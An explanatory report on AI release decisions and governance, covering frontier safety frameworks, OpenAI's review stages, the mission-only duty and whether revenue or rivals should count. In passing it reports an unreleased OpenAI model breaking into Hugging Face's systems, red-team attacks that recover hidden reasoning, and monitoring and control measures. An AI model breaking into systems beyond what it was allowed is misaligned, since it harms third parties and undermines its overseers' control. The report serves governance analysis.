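# Non-safety considerations in AI release and deployment decisions

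## How an AI model comes to be released, and what can weigh in the decision

A release decision is the choice of whether to make an AI model available outside the company that built it and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. A few companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, repeatedly make this decision for the most capable systems, called frontier models. The developer usually tests its own model, judges the results and sets the release date.

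Developers test a model before release because the same ability can be used to help or to harm. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for an engineer to repair can find the same flaw for an intruder. But the people who set the release date also know how much a launch would earn, what a competitor plans to announce next week and what they have promised their investors. These are non-safety considerations, meaning reasons for or against release other than the harm the model may do. Some developers work under rules that exclude such reasons from the decision, or allow them only after the model has met a safety standard.

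### Frameworks and thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the core of a sound framework is a rule that if a measurable sign of risk reaches a certain level, a measurable sign of protection must reach a matching level. Under this rule, a developer that cannot reach that level of protection should pause development or deployment until it can.

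The "if" half is usually a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research itself. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

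In cybersecurity, a model is at High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations automatically. It is at Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

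On 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have critical abilities, but it responded by extending its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). As a safety margin, the company treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but two weeks before the designation the rewriting was still in progress, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

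Developers use thresholds in different ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts Meta, whose thresholds work as tripwires that lead to "do not release" or "stop development", with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose thresholds work as ladders, with safety and security standards for each rung. Under the ladder approach, a developer can still release a model that reaches a higher rung after finishing the work those standards require, and people can argue about when that work is done.

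The frameworks may not commit companies to much. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and the older industries have had decades to develop their practice. Still, the scores reflect vague commitments, which make it hard for an outsider to predict what a company will do when a model crosses a threshold in its framework.

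### From checkpoint to general release

OpenAI has published enough of its procedure for a reader to follow one model through it, though in practice the stages overlap and a model may return to an earlier one.

A model starts as a checkpoint, a saved copy of its parameters at some point in training. The researchers who train it have the first evidence about it. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers the model if that is unclear. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk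 like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Dangerous-capability tests come next. Under OpenAI's procedure, staff run automated tests with preset scores that indicate the model may have crossed a capability threshold. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a model. The results go into a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads it and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which can mean expert attempts to break the model, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

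Accounts conflict over who produces this evidence inside OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026; OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Outsiders now supply some of the evidence too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal resources such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI still makes the decision.

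If the model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards need testing too. To guard against malicious users, the company can train the model to refuse, monitor its use, and restrict access to people it trusts. It can also guard against the model itself, such as by confining it to an isolated computing environment or requiring human approval of its actions. Staff then attack these safeguards and count how often they fail. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal evaluation in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. However, OpenAI built both the defence and the attack, and such figures cannot cover methods that the testers did not try.

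Results like these belong in a second document, the Safeguards Report, along with the known limits of the evidence and an estimate of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions.

Meanwhile, the company may already be using the model itself. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen before or without a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. At this stage, employees can connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account of that document. The most advanced systems often enter internal use first, yet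 Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than on external release. Some researchers suspect that many companies have no real procedure for deciding on it.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch a model. That person accepts or rejects the advisory group's recommendation and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI says leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its view. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. A decision is an override when the decider goes ahead despite a stated objection from those responsible for judging safety.

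A decision to release a model rarely gives everyone full access at once. A company can start with a few trusted organisations, widen access while it watches for abuse, and keep the model on its own servers throughout so that it can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, gives up that control because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. OpenAI's framework therefore requires a new review when a significant change in access, such as releasing weights or letting customers retrain the model, makes the earlier reports out of date. General release is often the last of several decisions, and the evidence for it includes what happened during limited access.

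### What else can weigh

At each of these stages the deciders may have reasons that do not concern harm. The main ones are these:

- Revenue. A finished model earns nothing until customers can use it, so every extra week of testing has a price.
- A rival's date. A company may hurry to launch ahead of a competitor's announcement. OpenAI said that its own pause in training had a competitive cost, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories hold comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).
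- Investors. A company about to raise money would like a new model on the market first, though it would also like to avoid a scandal in the same month.
- Reputation. Fear of a public failure favours delay, above all where a company's standing affects whom it can hire and how regulators treat it.
- Political favour. President Trump has resisted a voluntary slowdown, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported, which gives a company that wants his goodwill a reason to keep up its pace.
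- Staff morale. Researchers who have spent a year on a model want to see it in use, and some of their colleagues may resign if the company rushes it out.
- Scarce computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, and chips that do this work cannot serve customers. A shortage can also delay a launch, if the company could not meet demand.
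- Usefulness to users. In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give those who protect computer systems an advantage, and this favours getting advanced models to them early.

The last example shows that safety and non-safety considerations are harder to separate than the list suggests. If defenders use a model to close security holes, the release prevents harm, and a decision-maker could count that as a safety reason. A rival's launch can also be either kind of consideration, depending on how it affects the decision. As a threat to market share, it is a non-safety consideration. But OpenAI's advisory group also looks at comparable models from other developers when it judges how much danger a new release would add, which makes the rival's launch evidence about safety.

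"Safety" also needs a stated scope. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A danger can therefore be too small to meet the first definition but still fall within the second. A rule to consider only safety has quite different effects depending on which definition its author meant.

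Non-safety considerations can also affect a release before the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership also provides the resources for safety work, and a manager who is short of chips or time can give the testers less of both. The reports that reach the chief executive will then contain less evidence, even if nobody mentions revenue when deciding whether to release the model. A rule that covers only the final decision does not cover the earlier choice of how much to give the testers.

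### Three kinds of rule, and a separate question of who decides

Suppose a model has passed its tests and its residual risk is within the level the company accepts. Three more weeks of testing would probably uncover a few more weaknesses, but a rival launches on Tuesday.

Under a safety-only rule, the decider may not weigh non-safety considerations, so Tuesday is irrelevant. The company waits if the extra testing is worthwhile for safety. Such a rule needs either a threshold for acceptable risk or a way to count the harm a release prevents. Without one of these, a decider who saw any added risk in a launch could never approve it, because nothing could count in its favor.

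A safety floor is a minimum standard that a model must meet before other reasons can count. The model in the example has met it, so the company is free to launch before Tuesday. If the model had failed, no amount of revenue could have justified a launch. OpenAI's governance framework sets such a floor. The company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and a model within those levels "may be deployed". This wording permits a launch without requiring one, and it doesn't specify how to decide whether to launch a model that meets the standard.

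Under open balancing, the decider weighs expected harm against revenue, usefulness and other considerations, without a minimum safety standard. A large enough gain can therefore justify a release that such a standard would have stopped.

Real rules can mix these forms. Established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues summarise it, separates risk that nothing can justify, risk that an organisation should reduce where "reasonably practicable", and risk low enough to accept as it is. The upper limit of the middle band works as a floor. Inside the band, the organisation has room to balance, because what is practicable depends partly on cost.

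A safety floor is also a weak constraint if it is vaguely defined. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A chief executive who lets a rival's release date influence what counts as "acceptable" is weighing safety against competition, even if the policy calls safety a floor. Some frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, so their floor can drop when rivals lower their standards.

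All three kinds of rule concern what a decision-maker may consider. Rules about who decides are separate, and a company can have either kind without the other. It could give every release decision to a committee of independent scientists without instructions, leaving them free to consider the company's revenue. Or it could forbid its chief executive to consider revenue but still let the chief executive decide, with nobody able to check the reasons. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's company directors must consider only its mission, which is a rule about reasons. The decision-making part of its Preparedness Framework is mostly about who decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and answers to a board that can reverse it.

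Stelling and colleagues could not establish who has the final say or a veto in most of the twelve companies' frameworks. Only Anthropic documented a role resembling an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues point out that such roles and checks help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries.

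## Should anything but safety count?

A company that considers only safety will sometimes hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. Supporters of a safety-only rule accept that loss because they don't trust the people who profit from a launch to judge how much risk it is worth.

### Why leave the other reasons out

A company that launches a model collects the revenue, while most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Its executives can therefore accept a risk that everyone else would refuse. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about superintelligent systems, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to take even bigger gambles, even though they value their own survival. Its author calls any such figure very speculative, but the incentive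 does not depend on the exact figure, because a company that keeps more of the gains has reason to accept more risk to get them.

A large gain can also outweigh a severe but unlikely harm. Suppose a launch is worth $5 billion to a company and has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, a hundredth of the gain. Even if testers had underestimated the probability by a factor of fifty, the launch would still look worthwhile, so almost nothing they find can change the decision. The gain is also easier to estimate, because a sales team can forecast revenue, while the probability of an unprecedented disaster is close to a guess. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such decisions, where safety is critical, uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

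The calculation can also fail in the opposite direction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, points out that if a deployment has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity of the harm appears infinite. No benefit could then justify any launch. The result depends heavily on whether the people doing the calculation include extinction among the possible harms.

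A fixed rule is also easier to check. If a policy caps the risk, an auditor needs the cap and the evidence about the model. If the company instead weighs risk against benefits, the auditor also needs its revenue forecast, the value it placed on benefits to users, and the rate at which it traded those against harm. The company could adjust all of these after seeing the result. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers state the maximum risk they will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity. However, only rules that contain a number have this advantage. A rule that says "do not be influenced by revenue" is hard to check because an auditor cannot see what influenced the people making the decision.

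### What it means to exclude a reason

In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described what such a rule does. He called it an exclusionary reason, which *Requiem for a Concept* (Moore, 2023) defines as a reason not to act for certain reasons. In Raz's example, Colin promises his wife that he will choose their son's school based only on the son's interests. School fees would normally be a good reason to prefer the cheaper school, but the promise gives Colin a reason not to act on that reason. OpenAI's company directors are in a similar position with stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security issues.

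Excluding a reason is different from giving it little weight. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, gives the example of a teacher whose feelings about her students do not count towards their grades, however strong those feelings are. If a company counted safety ten times as heavily as revenue, enough revenue could still outweigh a safety concern, whereas if it excluded revenue, a launch worth $50 billion would have no advantage over one worth $5 million.

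The excluded reasons are still reasons. Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that, on Raz's view, Colin may think about the school fees and still has reason to avoid the burden of paying them, but he may not base his choice of school on them. Similarly, a chief executive under a safety-only rule can read the sales forecast and use it to decide how many chips to order, but not to decide whether the model is ready.

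Heuer adds that it matters whether an excluded reason favours keeping a commitment or breaking it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may not cancel because a neighbour is serving a nice brunch, but may keep the promise because lunch will be fun. Similarly, an executive who postpones an unsafe launch because she fears a scandal has not broken the rule, even though reputation is a non-safety consideration. Someone writing a release rule mainly needs to worry about non-safety reasons for going ahead.

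People can fail in their duty without acting on a forbidden reason, though. Heuer gives the example of a doctor, Sophie, who forgets one of the tests she must run before surgery. Heuer's solution is to require people to act on the balance of the reasons that remain once the forbidden ones are excluded. A chief executive who launches a model after the testers accidentally skipped an evaluation is in much the same position as Sophie, and a rule that banned only commercial motives would not cover the mistake.

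Adams rejects Raz's focus on motives, partly because people cannot choose what motivates them. On Adams's account, exclusion concerns what can justify a decision. American criminal courts exclude evidence in this way. If the police violated a defendant's rights to get a confession, the jury must ignore the confession, even if it is reliable. This version is more useful for a release rule because a reviewer could apply it without knowing what anyone was thinking. The reviewer could strike every line about revenue from the memo recommending a launch, then check whether the remaining lines still support launching.

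Critics doubt that a rule can make a valid reason stop counting. In a case Adams discusses, an animal is suffering at the roadside and the law forbids stopping. The critics don't see how the law could make the suffering irrelevant. Adams answers that roles and organisations can only function if they settle which considerations count for the people in them. This is a good reason to ignore a company's profit, which has no obvious place in a judgement about public safety. It is a weaker reason to ignore a patient whom the model would have helped, because her loss is as real as the harm the rule prevents and she never agreed to the rule.

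Moore sees a more modest role for some commitments. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew his judgement would be worse once he heard the Sirens. A company can likewise write its rule when no launch is pending, and trust that judgement over what it believes in launch week. But if this is the rule's only basis, the company may revise it whenever it can think clearly, whereas it cannot release itself from a promise to the public.

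### Acceptable risk

No release has zero risk, so a safety-only rule usually needs a limit on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

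Safety alone cannot determine these numbers. A regulator who cared only about safety would always choose a lower one, such as one in ten billion instead of one in a billion. Regulators have to stop somewhere because people want to fly and have electricity, and because each further reduction in risk takes resources. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a similar judgement in safety engineering, where the person responsible for a risk may deploy a system if the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

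This objection is correct, but non-safety considerations can still be excluded from individual launch decisions. Someone can weigh the benefits and drawbacks once, when setting the limit, and whoever decides on a particular launch can then apply the limit without weighing them again. It also helps if these are different people. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

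AI developers mostly set their own limits, and they tend to express them as capability thresholds, which don't specify how likely a model is to hurt anyone. The person deciding on a launch then has to finish the weighing that the developer should have done when it wrote the rule, with a launch date already scheduled.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of such benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers.

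The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models, based on the interests of people who already exist, suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. A critic in a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the moral stance behind the calculation is correct, or endorse it all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

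Bostrom's comparison also fits release decisions poorly. He asks when to build superintelligence, and the answer could affect whether people now alive get decades of extra life. A company that holds a finished model for eight weeks usually delays its benefits by about eight weeks. Waiting can also do more good than harm. Amodei himself now wants to slow AI development because he believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

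A safety-only rule can count the protective benefits that a delay withholds, and a developer can also deliver them early. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyzes a policy in which selected defenders get a model first and everyone else gets it after a window of τ years. If each year of delay causes a loss of K, the window causes a loss of Kτ. The chance that the defenders finish deploying the model before the window ends is 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ is the rate at which they deploy. If deployment takes six months on average, they have a 63% chance of finishing within a six-month window and an 86% chance within a twelve-month window. The second six months therefore cause as much loss as the first but add far less protection. The calculation also subtracts harm that accumulates before the release and allows for defenders finding a substitute elsewhere.

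Giving defenders early access addresses only part of the objection. A safety-only rule would still ignore a model's other benefits, such as faster cancer research or more productive small businesses, though a safety floor, which sets only a minimum level of safety, could still count them.

### A less careful rival

Suppose a competitor with weaker safeguards is about to release a similar model. Launching first might reduce total harm by drawing users away from the competitor's model, and in that case the competitor's plans are a safety consideration. A related argument applies when similar models are already available. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Holding it back would protect hardly anyone, which is part of the reasoning behind marginal-risk clauses.

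The problem with the argument about rivals is that every developer can make it at once. Each knows its own safeguards better than its competitors', so each can believe that it is the careful one and should launch first. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), if companies take account of the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

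Comparisons with models already on the market have a different weakness, because the baseline changes. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system add no more risk than the existing state of the art. That works if the existing systems are reasonably safe. In AI, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread, so a developer can find a less safe model to compare with.

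Small increases in risk also add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers could each add a minor marginal risk until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous model. If each release carried 10% more risk than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but after ten steps the risk would be about 2.6 times its starting level.

Other companies' models can still be relevant. A rule could count models that are already publicly available, measured against a fixed baseline, because outsiders can test them. It could exclude rivals' planned releases, because those are forecasts by an interested party.

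A company that follows such a rule alone may fall behind less careful rivals without making anyone safer. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it does little to justify letting each company write its own exception.

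### One model under three rules

Imagine a company with a finished model. Its staff estimate the expected harm of a launch at 2 and the benefit at 10, in the same units. The company's limit on expected harm is 1. In eight weeks, a rival will launch a model with an expected harm of 4.

Under open balancing, the company launches today, because a benefit of 10 minus a harm of 2 leaves a gain of 8. The launch would be a net loss only if the harm were more than five times the estimate. Suppose eight more weeks of work would cut the harm to 1, but launching alongside the rival would cost 3 in lost sales. Waiting would then be worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, so the company still launches today. The result also depends on who receives the benefit. If 9 of the 10 is the company's own revenue, the public gets a benefit of 1 and a harm of 2, and counting only the public's benefit and harm would rule out the launch.

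Under a safety floor, the company waits because the harm, at 2, is above the ceiling. A safety-only rule with the same ceiling also requires it to wait today. The two rules differ after the eight weeks of work, when the harm has fallen to 1. If another month of testing would reduce it to 0.7, only the safety floor lets the company skip that month for the sake of revenue.

A safety-only rule can also work without a ceiling, by counting the harm that a launch prevents. The launch then changes total harm by 2 − 4s, where s is the share of the rival's harm that the company would prevent by launching first. It reduces total harm only if s is more than one half.

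| Rule | Launch prevents none of the rival's harm | Launch prevents a quarter | Launch prevents three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open balancing | Launch (net gain 8) | Launch (net gain 9) | Launch (net gain 11) |
| Safety floor, ceiling of 1 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Safety-only, ceiling of 1 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Safety-only, counting harm prevented | Wait (adds 2) | Wait (adds 1) | Launch (removes 1) |

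The share s is the easiest input to skew because nobody can observe it, even afterwards. It compares what the rival did with what it would have done otherwise. Raising the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to reverse the conclusion. The true share may be low for deliberate misuse, because criminals will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, while ordinary customers may stay with whichever model came first.

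The rival can do the same calculation. If it rates its own model at 2 and the other company's at 4, and also expects to prevent three quarters of the other's harm, both companies conclude that launching first is safer. Both launch, and the total harm is 6 by either company's figures.

A company could get around the ceiling in the same way if it were allowed to subtract the harm its launch would prevent from a rival's model. With a ceiling of 1, a model with an estimated harm of 2 would pass as soon as someone claimed that launching it would prevent a quarter of the rival's 4. Without that subtraction, the company has to reduce its own model's harm to 1, and outsiders can test whether it has because the model already exists.

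## What the developers' rules and the law say may be weighed

The clearest rule now in force against weighing certain considerations applies only to OpenAI's board. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and kept it under the control of its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the change and agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose it. One condition, the mission-only duty, limits the reasons on which directors may base a safety decision.

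### The mission-only duty

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when addressing safety and security issues, and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, uses nearly the same words and places the duty in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Neither text makes an exception for an emergency, a rival's launch or a threat to the company's survival.

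The duty applies to the board, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive normally decides whether to launch a model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sits on the board, so the duty covers him at least when he acts as a director. Neither text mentions the researchers, product managers and safety advisers who prepare the decision. Unless OpenAI extends the duty to them, a manager who shortens a test to protect a launch date has not clearly broken it.

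Neither state defines "safety and security" precisely. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by members of two advocacy groups, found that OpenAI had not published its own interpretation. The phrase surely covers whether to release a model with newly discovered hacking abilities. It is less clear whether it covers selling the model to an army, or giving testers half the chips they asked for. The campaign wants OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign also regretted that the duty does not explicitly extend to lobbying.

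The definition matters because the exclusion does not apply to decisions that OpenAI's board treats as commercial. For those decisions, Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects.

### Why the mission is wider than safety

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A launch can serve that mission by doing good as well as by avoiding harm. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, mentioned access to information and faster medical research among the benefits she hoped for. A director can therefore count such benefits in favour of a release, whereas a safety-only rule would forbid counting them.

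In the earlier example, the model had an expected harm of 2 and a benefit of 10. A director under the mission-only duty would wait if most of that benefit were the company's revenue, but could launch if all of it went to patients and small businesses. A safety-only rule that capped expected harm at 1 would require the company to wait in both cases.

A director might also defend revenue as a means to the mission, arguing that money from a launch benefits humanity by paying for safety research or keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful companies. The wording rules out shareholders' gains as a reason, but it doesn't clearly rule out this argument. To apply the duty honestly, a board could ask whether the argument would still persuade it if shareholders received none of the money.

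Some of OpenAI's leaders also regard wide release as a form of safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed. A director who agrees with them could count wide distribution as a safety reason to approve a release, even if a more cautious colleague would count it as a reason for delay.

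The nonprofit also has money at stake. At the restructuring, its stake of about 26% in the company was worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that gives it a right to more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this target gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and could bias the committee's decisions about deployment. The nonprofit's gain is a stockholder's financial interest, which the duty excludes. But the nonprofit spends its money on charitable work, so a director could also describe the gain as a benefit to humanity, and neither state's text settles which description is right.

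The mission's wording has caused some confusion too. Fortune (2026) reported that a tax form released in November 2025 left "safely" out of the mission statement, though every earlier filing had included it. OpenAI Report Card, an advocacy site, presents this as removing safety from the mission. The legal effect is probably smaller. The California agreement ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form does not amend, and Delaware's account of the mission includes "safe development and distribution". But anyone drafting a similar duty should quote the mission in full, because the duty depends on the mission's wording.

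### The committee's powers and the two boards

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety of OpenAI's model development and deployment. Under the California agreement, it holds an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand further safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so a model can pass every test in the Preparedness Framework and still not be released.

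Nothing in the agreement lets the committee order a release that management wants to delay, or obliges it to stop a release at any stated level of risk. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested delays twice. The exact limits of the committee's authority are in a board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and OpenAI has published neither. According to Not For Private Gain, the members serve part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff.

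Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it supervises, by OpenAI Report Card's count. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021. Christiano joined the board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who serves only the nonprofit. He also joined the committee. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

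The other nine have duties that depend on the item on the agenda. They balance shareholders' interests against the public's when deciding on pricing, but must disregard shareholders entirely when deciding on safety. The California agreement requires annual training on this, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The agreement also requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but lets that board judge who is independent. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The words "or any other interest" should bar directors from considering such ties in a safety decision, just as they bar them from considering the share price.

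Shareholders also have some influence over who applies the duty. Only the nonprofit can appoint company directors, but shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. They could use this power against a director who had blocked a profitable launch. The nonprofit could appoint a replacement with similar views, so shareholders cannot easily take over the board this way, but a director who wants to stay has a reason to avoid displeasing them.

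### Enforcing and changing the duty

Either attorney general could act if the nonprofit's directors neglected their duties. A San Francisco court hears disputes under the California agreement, which OpenAI cannot end without the state's written consent. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in who controls the company, a new mission for it or a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights. It must also announce in advance any material change to the committee's authority.

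These protections have gaps. The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. The list of changes that need 21 days' notice also doesn't include amendments to the mission-only duty. Deleting the duty would contradict what OpenAI told California it would put in place, and Delaware separately requires advance notice of significant governance changes. Either state would therefore have grounds to object, but it would have been simpler to include the duty, the most important clause, on the list.

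In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company. It alleges that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to the conduct the mission-only duty is meant to prevent. But the complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, under which the state can argue about what OpenAI did and what it told the public without having to prove what any director was thinking. The case also concerns testing inside the company, and the duty covers safety decisions made long before a release.

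OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had published none by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to use its first report to define "safety and security" and explain when the committee had intervened. Such a report would help enforce the duty more than another promise to follow it would, because a prosecutor or journalist could compare individual decisions with the definition.

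### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework and found it weaker on several points:

- The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches the Critical level. The governance framework has no such commitment.
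- The Preparedness Framework covers internal deployment, while the governance framework mostly covers models that OpenAI offers to the public.
- The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluators and stress tests. Under the governance framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.
- The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, which the governance framework does not.

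OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the governance framework, but no law directly requires it to follow the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders therefore have the most trouble enforcing the stricter promises, which are in the Preparedness Framework. Those promises can still be used in court, since California has accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of misleading the public by failing to follow its own internal policies. But such a claim depends on what the company told people, so a company could avoid it by promising less.

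The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it omits the committee's power to halt a release that meets the thresholds. It also does not specify the safeguards a Critical model needs, and OpenAI had not published the revision meant to add them when it rated Astra Critical. In November, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

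Whoever chooses the safeguards this late already knows which ones would delay the launch, and by how long.

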